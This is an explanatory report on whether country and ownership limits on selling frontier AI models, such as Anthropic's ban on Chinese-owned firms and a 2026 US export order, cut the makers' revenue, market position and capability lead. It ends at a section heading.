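# Do limits on where frontier AI models may be sold reduce their makers' revenue and lead?

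## What the limits are and how models are sold across borders

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including the American firms Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and people and businesses in much of the world pay to use them. A sales limit is any rule that bars a provider from serving customers because of their location, nationality or owner. Companies write such rules into their terms of service, and governments impose them by law, usually on grounds of national security. How much the limits hurt the seller depends partly on how models are sold, which is less like shipping goods than the legal terms suggest.

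### How a model earns money abroad

The fullest public accounts are from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, attributes nearly two-thirds of the 2025 total to the United States, which means customers elsewhere paid a little over $1.5 billion. Most sales limits can affect only this foreign revenue, though a rule about nationality or ownership may also cover customers in the United States.

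The simplest channel is the subscription, in which a person or an office pays a fixed monthly fee for an app. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, lists individual plans from $20 to $200 a month. The larger channel is metered use, most of it through API access. The customer's own software sends requests over the internet to a model that stays on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. The customer pays by the token, a fragment of text. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Metered use made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up the rest.

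Revenue is also concentrated among large customers. By Sacra's figures, some 11,900 customers who each generated at least $100,000 over twelve months supplied 74% of revenue, an average of roughly $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, at around $230 each. A limit that excludes a few dozen large foreign companies can therefore reduce revenue more than one that excludes a hundred thousand individual subscribers.

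Many of these customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, on an existing cloud bill, instead of directly from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that such cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies take a share of these sales. 龙 (2026), in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, cites a Reuters calculation that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents on each dollar sold this way.

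The cloud company's cut makes lost revenue harder to estimate because AI companies account for it differently. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of a sale through Microsoft, about 20 cents on the dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If a limit stopped the same one-dollar cloud sale at each company, Anthropic's reported revenue would fall by a dollar and OpenAI's by about 20 cents.

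A provider can also license the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker. Licensing hardly figures in Anthropic's accounts, where metered use and subscriptions add up to total revenue. Weights cross borders widely when developers publish them. Sacra gives the example of Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory with open-weight models: the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the American hosting firm Fireworks sells access to Kimi K3 from servers in the United States. A developer that publishes its weights has little control over who uses the model, and the host can collect the usage fees.

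### Who sets the limits, and how they define a barred customer

A supplier can limit where it sells its models without any legal duty to do so. Anthropic has long declined to serve certain regions, and it later extended the refusal to companies controlled by owners from those regions. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* describes this extension as a first for a major American AI company. The supplier's home government can also impose a limit, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two new models. The customer's government can close its market too. China officially blocks American chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT, according to The Decoder.

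Several of these limits can apply to the same customer, which makes it hard to tell which one loses the seller revenue. If the Chinese government already keeps a household in Shanghai from using Claude, Anthropic's terms of service have not lost the company that sale. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that the US government may restrict dealings with Chinese customers and that the Chinese government may respond with limits on American models, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

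Limits differ in who sets them and in the test they use to decide whom to bar. A location test depends on where the customer is, as with Anthropic's list of unsupported regions. A nationality test, which the June 2026 order used, depends on the citizenship of the person using the model, wherever that person is. An ownership test requires the provider to find out who owns the customer. Anthropic's version bars any organisation that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

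The tests can give different results for the same customer. For example, a software firm in Singapore that is wholly owned by a group in Beijing would pass a location test, since the provider can sell in Singapore, but fail an ownership test. Under a nationality test like the one from June 2026, an American engineer at the firm could use the model but her Singaporean colleague could not.

The limits also differ in what the provider has to know. It can tell at least roughly where a customer is from a billing address or an internet connection. Finding out who owns a customer takes research into company records, but only once per customer. Nationality can differ from user to user, and an ordinary business account does not reveal it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that developers and the companies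 that buy from them would therefore have to consider checking users' nationality.

### The American export rules

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain foreign places or persons. In the United States, the main statute for commercial products is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Most American products leave the country without a licence. Whether a product needs one depends on some combination of what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If it does, the seller must apply to the Bureau before exporting it, and the Bureau can refuse.

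Some requirements depend on who the recipient is. The Entity List is a public register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send a listed party many items that would otherwise not require one. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, has been on the list since 2019. The list names each party, so exporters can check their customers against it.

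The Bureau can also tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular product or customer. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. It takes effect without a published rule or comment period, and it binds only the company that receives it. The June 2026 order took this form, and the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called its use for AI models, and for access to them, unprecedented. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later told a congressional committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. Because such a letter restricts only one company, competitors are free to take its customers, whereas a general rule burdens all American providers of similar models.

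The letter that lifted the order on June 30 freed the models for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer, including deemed export or deemed reexport", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An export sends an item out of the United States. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user or use within the same foreign country. A deemed export happens within the United States. If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national who works there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign for this purpose. A deemed reexport is the same kind of release made abroad, to a citizen of a third country. Restrictions based on nationality can therefore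 apply to a provider's own staff.

Model weights fit this scheme fairly well because they are a file with a sender and a recipient, and the provider can name the recipient in a licence application before sending it. A provider also sends the file across a border when it copies its weights to a data centre abroad to serve customers from there.

API access fits export law less well, because the customer sends a question and gets back text while the weights don't move. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau itself reasoned that a company renting out computing capacity ships no goods, software or technology to the user. One could argue that a model's reply is sometimes technology in the legal sense, for instance when it explains how to make a controlled component. But then the export would be that reply, and most of the model's use is for ordinary work such as spreadsheets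 and emails. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order, treats as unsettled whether a provider who answers a foreigner's prompt has exported anything.

Licensing also fits API access poorly in practice. A licence suits a known buyer and a definite shipment, whereas an API provider answers a continuous stream of requests, often from users of another company's product who reach the model through a cloud marketplace. Nobody can reliably recall weights once they have been sent abroad, so a control on them has to take effect beforehand. API access is easier to restrict late because the provider can switch it off at any time, but this also means that a government can end revenue the seller is already earning.

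### The rule of January 2025

The US government tried to control model weights before it tried to control access to models. On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim rule that had formally taken effect two days earlier and gave companies until May 15 to comply. Most of the rule concerned advanced computer chips, which it made subject to a worldwide licence requirement. It extended a similar requirement to the non-public weights of certain advanced models, as the law firm Covington explained in *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, a threshold meant to single out the largest models.

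It would have been the first American export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). No one ever had to comply with it, because on May 13, two days before the compliance date, the new administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule, including the control on weights, and told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau promised a formal repeal and a replacement. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier.

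Those reasons amount to a claim that sales limits hurt the seller's country, but the announcement included no estimate of the damage. The episode provides no basis for one either, because no company had to turn away a customer under the control on model weights. It did leave a gap in the rules, and when officials became alarmed about two models thirteen months later, they sent a letter to one firm.

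### Revenue, market position and capability lead

A limit may reduce a provider's revenue, its market share, or its models' lead over competitors' models. These harms are easy to confuse, and each is measured against what would have happened without the limit, which nobody observes.

For revenue, the comparison is with what the firm would have earned over the same period. Simply looking at sales before and after is close to useless in this industry. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of a year earlier, and a loss of several percent would disappear inside such growth. A rough way to set up the sum is

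lost revenue = barred demand × (1 − leakage) − replacement sales.

Barred demand is what the excluded customers would have spent with the provider. Leakage is the share of that demand that still reaches the provider's models by another route, such as a reseller. Replacement sales are sales the provider can make to others only because excluding these customers freed scarce computing capacity. Suppose barred demand is $100 million and leakage is 30 percent. The provider loses $70 million at first. If it then makes $40 million in replacement sales, the loss falls to $30 million.

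The replacement term may be large. Sacra notes that Anthropic blamed its thinner margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. This suggests that the firm had more demand than it could serve with cheap capacity. However, the sum leaves out customers whom the limit does not cover but who go elsewhere because they fear the next one will cover them.

Market position means the provider's standing relative to its competitors, including its share of spending or use and how firmly its customers are attached to it. It can worsen while revenue rises. Any comparison has to account for what competitors are allowed to sell, because a customer whom every American provider must refuse cannot move to another American provider. Market position is also hard to measure. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace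 for API access, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, but OpenRouter cautions that tokens do not translate directly into spending. A model with a low price per token can process many tokens and still bring in little revenue.

The capability lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months or as a gap on a benchmark. A sales limit can affect both developers, so measuring its effect on the lead takes two comparisons. The first compares the seller's model with the one it would have built if it had kept the barred customers' money and spent some of it on research and computing. The second compares the rival's model with the one it would have built if it had been able to buy access, whether to help its engineers work or for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. If a limit slows the rival more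 than the seller, the lead grows even though the seller's revenue has fallen. But the lead may shrink if the limit sends customers and their money to the rival.

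## The competing positions and the questions that divide them

The debate over sales limits is mostly about which of these effects is larger. Anthropic and the American advocates of strict export controls think a limit slows the rival much more than it costs the seller. Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, think the customers a country turns away end up funding its rivals' progress. Other commentators expect refused customers to buy something similar elsewhere, in which case a limit set by one firm or one country may change little for either side. Much of this debate began over computer chips, and not all of it applies to models.

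### Limits cost little and protect the lead

*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains why Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, so their use of Claude might end up serving the Chinese military. It also worried that they could distil Claude to improve their own models and then compete with American firms around the world.

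The claim that barring Chinese-owned customers costs American firms little depends on how little those firms were already selling to them. *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, a report from the news agency AFP carried by RTÉ, quotes Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who spent 15 years at international firms in China, as saying the immediate commercial effect "may be modest". He reasons that American providers already faced barriers in China and that the affected groups had been choosing Chinese models anyway.

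Anthropic acknowledges that the limit costs it money and appears to consider the loss worthwhile. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and described this as acting against its short-term interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue "or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, though that remark covers more than China.

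Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, explains how limits are supposed to protect the lead. Chinese laboratories have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few advanced chips. By Anthropic's account, they have stayed close to the American frontier by smuggling in American chips or using them in data centres abroad, and by gaining access to American models despite the bans. They can then distil the models, using outputs collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts, or use the models in their own research. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies cut off access to both the chips and the models, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That range is part of a scenario for 2028, and the paper does not derive it.

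On this view, a lead of a year or two is valuable because it may grow by itself. Amodei suggested in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI systems would help build better AI systems, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If he is right, it is worth losing some revenue to keep a rival a few months further behind at the critical time.

Other American advocates of strict controls make a similar case, mostly about hardware. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee that providing China with the best AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026). In Senate testimony two months later, David Feith (2026) cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of what was at stake, particularly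 in hacking and cyber defence. He identified chip smuggling and legal loopholes as the weak points in the controls. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also treats access to computing power as a key factor in how fast AI progresses.

All of this assumes that refusing a customer slows down a rival developer, which is doubtful for most of the customers an ownership test bars. A Chinese-owned hotel group in Thailand that uses Claude to answer guests' emails, for example, has no AI laboratory, so Anthropic loses a sale by refusing it without delaying anyone's next model. Anthropic can still argue that Beijing could compel the group to hand over its access, or that a provider cannot reliably tell hotels from fronts for laboratories. But it would then be giving up revenue from every barred customer for a benefit that comes from refusing only a few of them.

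The case also assumes that a lead in models is worth having for its own sake. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks of Amodei's argument: "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" He also asks why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little beside model quality. A sales limit could widen the gap on a benchmark but have little effect on the outcomes governments care about.

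Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since the Chinese laboratories are its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for regulation. Sacks said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). He was objecting to efforts to brand Chinese open-weight models as the product of stolen intellectual property, which he thought would hurt the American developers who build on them. Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned customers fits his charge less well, because the company lost sales as a result. Controls on chips suit the company better, because it needs large amounts of the same scarce hardware that Chinese laboratories want.

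### Limits forfeit revenue and build up rivals

Huang made his fullest case in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China has about 40 percent of the world's technology industry and half of its AI developers. While those developers write software for Nvidia's chips, the models they publish run best on Nvidia's chips, and as the models spread to India, the Middle East and Africa, so does demand for American hardware. If Washington forbids the sales, he argued, the developers will turn to Huawei and write their software for its chips, and Huawei will gain the revenue and scale to improve them. Eventually the rest of the world will adopt Chinese models that run best on Chinese hardware.

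He thought this had already begun. In May 2025, the German broadcaster DW reported that he had called the controls "a failure" because Chinese buyers were settling for the "second best" option. He later said the policy "has already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. He also did not expect the customers to come back easily. He told Patel that computing ecosystems "are hard to replace", unlike car brands, which buyers can switch from one day to the next.

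Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate there. He also noted that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, so moving between them is evidently possible. Huang replied that moving takes a lot of work, which is true but a weaker claim than lock-in.

Patel then pointed out a tension in Huang's case. China has little to gain from buying Nvidia's chips if Huawei's are a good substitute, but if they are a poor one, Nvidia would be selling China something it lacks. Huang answered that buyers without a better choice take the one they have, and that Nvidia's chips are better mainly because programmers find them easier to use. But easier programming also helps a laboratory train models. Huang eventually accepted the point and said it did not matter much: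 "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" His position is therefore that the sales do help the rival but benefit American industry more.

Sacks judges the AI race by market share. In June 2025 he said in Washington that if American technology made up 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years, "that's winning in my view", according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. He applied the same test in Pittsburgh the next month, with Huawei as the rival, according to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. In an interview posted on Dailymotion he extended it to models, naming those of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek alongside Huawei's chips. He said countries that cannot buy American technology will "turn to China", as he believed they had done with 5G mobile networks.

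The Trump administration built this idea into a programme to export American AI as a package, or "stack", of chips, models and applications. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said of the race with China that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by the tokens that each country's technology processes, which would count models as well as chips. He also defended some chip sales to China, arguing that every sale Nvidia makes there deprives Huawei of money it could spend on development. Axios noted that this was inconsistent with the administration's demand for a cut of chipmakers' sales in China, which leaves the American firms less to spend.

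For models, the risk to revenue goes beyond the customers a limit excludes. American laboratories and cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect to sell the best models worldwide. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned of the effect on customers everywhere: "You can't rely on something that could be switched off." Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), which quoted him, added that companies' reluctance to sign contracts could cap revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

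How much of this revenue is at stake depends on whether the seller has spare goods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, points out that Nvidia cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so a chip sold in China is one that an American buyer goes without. Until supply meets demand, a ban on sales to China redirects Nvidia's revenue more than it reduces it. The revenue at stake also depends on having willing buyers, and Axios reported that by September 2025 Beijing had told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips.

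Another problem with relying on dependence to give the United States leverage is that a supplier has leverage only if customers believe it might cut them off, and that belief gives them a reason to leave. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes the case for selling to China as a bet that dependency will turn into leverage. The bet seems best for a government that never has to use the threat. China's restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, gave Beijing the upper hand in trade talks, but they also led other countries to begin looking to mine their own.

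Nvidia had an obvious interest in Huang's argument, since it sells the chips. He accused supporters of controls of sacrificing a whole market for "the benefit of one company", apparently Anthropic. Rhodium Group recounts that Huang resigned in November 2026 at the request of Nvidia's board, in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* raises the possibility that some AI companies didn't speak up for controls because they feared losing their allocation of Nvidia chips, though Huang denied that Nvidia retaliates in this way.

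### Limits mostly move sales elsewhere

Many people argue that refused customers simply buy from someone else, but few of them conclude that limits are harmless. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, predicted that most foreigners who lost access to the best American models would switch to "good enough" Chinese ones at a fraction of the price. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington research group, told Axios that an export control always encourages alternative suppliers. He added that uncertainty about future access to American models is "a big advantage to open models", because nobody can switch off a model that the customer already holds. Both men expect sales to shift and America's competitors to benefit, so their view of the consequences is close to that of Huang and Sacks.

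The conclusion that limits neither cost nor protect much also requires that the customers who move do little to strengthen the company that gets them. That is easiest to believe when only one company sets the limit. If Anthropic refuses a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group and OpenAI accepts it, the revenue stays in the American industry. The risk of distillation also remains, because a laboratory that wants to distil an American model can use OpenAI's instead. Anthropic loses the sale, though replacement sales may make up for part of it. Cook's remark that many Chinese groups had already chosen local models also suggests that limits have little effect.

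When a limit covers a whole country, customers there have to choose between a foreign model, an open-weight model and going without. The effect depends on how good the substitutes are. Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), which suggests that business customers saw a real difference at the time. But a customer with no access to Claude compares a Chinese model only with whatever else is available, and may find it adequate for summarising documents or writing routine code.

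Chinese model makers benefit when buyers come to think of access to American models as unreliable and Chinese models as good enough. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, bought Lo's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, in 2016.

### How far the arguments about chips apply to models

Huang and Alperovitch argued almost entirely about chips. Sacks began with chips and later added models, while Krishnan spoke of both from the start. Amodei's January 2025 essay was about chips, and in it he expressly took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models. By May 2026 his company was treating access to chips and models as parts of the same problem.

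A chip is a lasting asset that the buyer can use for any purpose, including training a competing model from scratch, and the seller cannot take it back. A customer with API access receives only the model's answers, and only for as long as the provider allows. The case for refusing chips to a laboratory therefore does not necessarily justify refusing model access to an insurance company, though it applies fairly well to developers who would distil the model or use it in their research. Even for those developers, a limit on model sales may add less if chip controls work well, because a laboratory needs a certain amount of computing power to distil effectively, as Anthropic itself notes.

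Huang's warning about ecosystems applies somewhat less to models than to chips. A company that has spent years writing software for one kind of chip would have to spend a lot to change. Switching between models usually takes less work, and Axios reports that companies already hesitate to commit to one laboratory in case a competitor releases something better. Customers who are refused a model are therefore likely to leave sooner than chip buyers, but they should also return sooner. This weakens the claim that a lost customer is lost for good, except where a customer has built its own systems around downloaded weights.

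The worry about reliability, by contrast, is stronger for models than for chips. A bank that owns its chips can keep using them after an export ban, but a bank that uses Claude over the internet can lose access within hours. This gives foreign customers more reason to keep a second supplier ready, even if no limit ever applies to them.

The location of the refused customers also matters. Sacks said there were good arguments for withholding the best chips from China, but that if the United States restricted sales to the rest of the world, "I think we'll regret it", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. Anthropic also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, so the two largely agree on sales outside China. They have even less to dispute about selling models inside China, because Beijing blocks American chatbots there.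 Most of the remaining dispute is over Chinese-owned companies that operate abroad. The June 2026 order, however, cut off customers in allied countries whom both sides wanted to serve.

### The four questions

The remaining dispute is over how much demand the makers turn away, who serves it instead, whether buyers can get around the limits, and whether the makers' lead depends on revenue or access.

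The two sides tend to measure different things when they estimate demand. Huang's 40 percent is China's share of the technology industry, not what Chinese companies would spend on American models if nobody stopped them. Cook's "modest" refers to the immediate effect of one company's rule. The useful figure is the demand that the limits block after allowing for every other barrier, and it lies between these two. That figure leaves out the customers Reid had in mind, who may hold back without being barred and cannot be counted from a list of closed accounts.

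Whether a seller's loss benefits a rival depends on where the refused customer goes. A customer who moves from Anthropic to Google shifts revenue from one American company to another. If the customer moves to DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory may earn money and learn from how its product is used. If the customer runs a Chinese open-weight model on American servers, the laboratory may earn nothing, although its model becomes more widely used. If the customer gives up on the project, no competitor benefits. Anthropic argues that businesses have adopted China's open models more slowly than the attention paid to them suggests. If so, fewer sales have moved to Chinese developers than Lo expects, but that may change as the models improve.

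If many barred companies still get access to a model, the limit costs the provider little revenue but also gives it little protection. Anthropic has itself reported a good deal of such evasion. It extended its rule because Chinese companies were still getting access through foreign subsidiaries, and eight months later it complained of fraudulent accounts.

However, a limit can block most of the barred sales by value and still fail to protect the lead. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a billion dollars of trade in chips can be hidden but a hundred billion is much harder to hide, so smuggling alone could not supply the millions of chips that he thought the most advanced AI would need. The same reasoning does not apply to model outputs, because a laboratory can learn from Claude with far less use than a whole country's. A provider might turn away 95 percent of barred demand,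 measured in dollars, while the remaining 5 percent included the laboratories it most wanted to exclude. It would then lose nearly all the revenue that a fully enforced limit would take away, but its lead would be much less protected.

The evidence on whether revenue or access matters more is mixed, and much of it again concerns chips. According to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of chips and computing resources the most severe problem. These statements suggest that a lack of customers is not the main thing holding Chinese laboratories back. Neither man was talking about access to American models, so the statements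 do not show that it matters as much as chips do.

Anthropic's own argument partly supports the other side. The *2028* paper says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to keep up, and that revenue and financing give American laboratories a "colossal capital advantage". If money matters that much, a limit that sends paying customers to a Chinese laboratory gives it some of the revenue it lacks and slightly reduces the American firm's advantage. The effect could still be small, but Anthropic cannot consistently treat revenue as decisive for the American lead and as unimportant when it turns customers away.

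The answer also depends on how quickly the lead develops. Rhodium Group traces the American dispute over controls to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. In its full form, which does not exist yet, models would produce their successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the first country to get there may gain a decisive lead. If so, what a rival can do in the next few months matters most, and access is more important than revenue, which takes time to turn into data centres and trained models. Huang and his allies expect AI to develop in a more ordinary way. In that case, income from foreign customers would have time to fund a great deal of research over ten years, whichever country's companies receive it.

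## What refusing Chinese-owned customers has cost

Anthropic's ownership rule is the best available case for measuring the demand lost to a sales limit, because the company chose the limit itself and one of its executives estimated the loss, in September 2025, at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". That was a noticeable sum for Anthropic at the time, but a year later the company was taking in as much every two days. Any estimate of the cost since then depends mostly on whether the barred customers' spending would have grown as fast as that of other customers.

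### The rule of September 2025

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic changed its terms to exclude Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. It already refused customers located in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but its earlier terms let a Chinese company buy Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese groups had set up subsidiaries in Singapore to obtain American technology.

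Anthropic's ban covers any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region. The only definite test is whether more than 50 percent of the organisation is owned from such a region, including through intermediate companies. If a Shanghai company owns all of a Luxembourg holding company that owns 70 percent of a Dublin software firm, the Dublin firm can no longer use Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Ireland.

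The rule took effect immediately. It applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company as well as to those who buy directly, and the Financial Times named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups it might affect. As described earlier, Anthropic's reasons were that Beijing can compel these companies to cooperate with its intelligence services and that they might distil Claude. Anthropic added that people who work at such companies could not easily resist the pressure, whatever their own wishes. That reasoning applies to a shipping firm as well as an AI laboratory, and the announcement made no exception for harmless industries or small customers.

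Anthropic was already refusing customers in China before this change, so Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) wasn't quite right to call it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) more accurately describes the change as a wider restriction that now included the overseas operations of Chinese-owned firms. The executive's estimate therefore covers Chinese-owned businesses outside China, but not what Anthropic might have sold inside China if its own terms and the Chinese government had both allowed it.

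### What the estimate leaves open

The executive gave the figure to the Financial Times, and Semafor and The Decoder both repeat it without saying what period it covers. It could be what the barred customers were spending per year, what Anthropic expected to lose by the end of 2025, or a total over a longer period. Amodei's later statement that the company had given up several hundred million dollars does not settle which is correct.

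The executive was more likely projecting from the faster pace of sales in the summer of 2025 than reporting what the barred customers had already spent. According to its accounts, Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months before July 2025 was at most about $1.55 billion, the sum of $1.163 billion from the first half of 2025 and all of its 2024 revenue. If the barred customers had spent $200–300 million in that time, they would have supplied at least 13 to 19 percent of the total, which seems high for a group that excluded everyone in China.

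It is also unclear from the published accounts of the interview whether the figure is gross, meaning everything the barred customers would have paid, or net of replacement sales and perhaps of the cost of serving those customers. According to The Decoder, the executive expected some of the business to go to competitors, which suggests a gross figure.

The fees Anthropic pays cloud companies also make a small difference. If the barred customers bought through Amazon and Google about as often as other customers did, about $94–141 million of a $200–300 million loss in revenue would have come through them. Anthropic paid 16 cents on the dollar for such sales in 2025, so at that rate it would have saved $15–23 million in fees. The cloud companies would have lost those fees, along with any other business the customers took elsewhere, and Anthropic's estimate includes neither loss.

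### The estimate against the accounts

About 47 percent of Anthropic's $4.585 billion revenue in 2025 came through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short item from the Chinese newswire 财联社. The newswire also reported that about a third of revenue came from outside the United States, in line with the US share given earlier. It attributed both figures to Anthropic's listing documents nearly four weeks before the company filed them publicly.

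If "low hundreds of millions" means $200–300 million a year, the loss is 4 to 7 percent of 2025 revenue. It would equal 13 to 20 percent of revenue from outside the United States, but this comparison is less exact because the rule also excludes Chinese-owned companies in the United States.

The company then grew so fast that the same $200–300 million was less than 1 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) gives revenue of $4.731 billion for the first quarter, $11.555 billion for the second and $16.956 billion for the third, which adds up to $33.242 billion.

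But that comparison assumes that the barred customers would have gone on spending what they spent in 2025 while Anthropic's sales to everyone else multiplied. Suppose instead that they had kept their share of revenue:

lost revenue in 2026 = (estimated loss ÷ 2025 revenue) × 2026 revenue.

With a loss of $200 million, this gives 0.2 ÷ 4.585 × 33.242, or about $1.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026. With $300 million, it gives about $2.2 billion. The calculation that puts the loss at under 1 percent and the one that puts it at 4 to 7 percent both use the executive's estimate, and differ only in their assumption about growth.

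The missing period matters as well, though less. The table below applies the constant-share calculation to three readings of the estimate.

| What $200–300 million means | Revenue to compare it with | Share of revenue | Same share of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's spending, set against all of 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4–7% | $1.5–2.2 billion |
| A year's spending, set against the pace of sales in the third quarter of 2025 | $5.5 billion | 4–5% | $1.2–1.8 billion |
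| The total loss from September 5 to the end of 2025 | about $2.4 billion | 8–12% | $2.7–4.1 billion |

The last reading implies that Chinese-owned firms outside China provided around a tenth of Anthropic's revenue. That is possible, but a tenth seems rather large given that Cook described the immediate commercial effect as "modest".

Quarterly revenue growth has varied so much that it would hide even a moderately large loss from the rule. Growth fell from 76 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 48 percent in the fourth, the first full quarter under the rule, but a loss of 4 to 7 percent of revenue would account for only about 6 to 10 percentage points of that drop. In the next quarter growth rose to 132 percent with the rule still in force. These swings probably have more to do with new models and new computing capacity than with the rule.

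### How fast the barred customers would have grown

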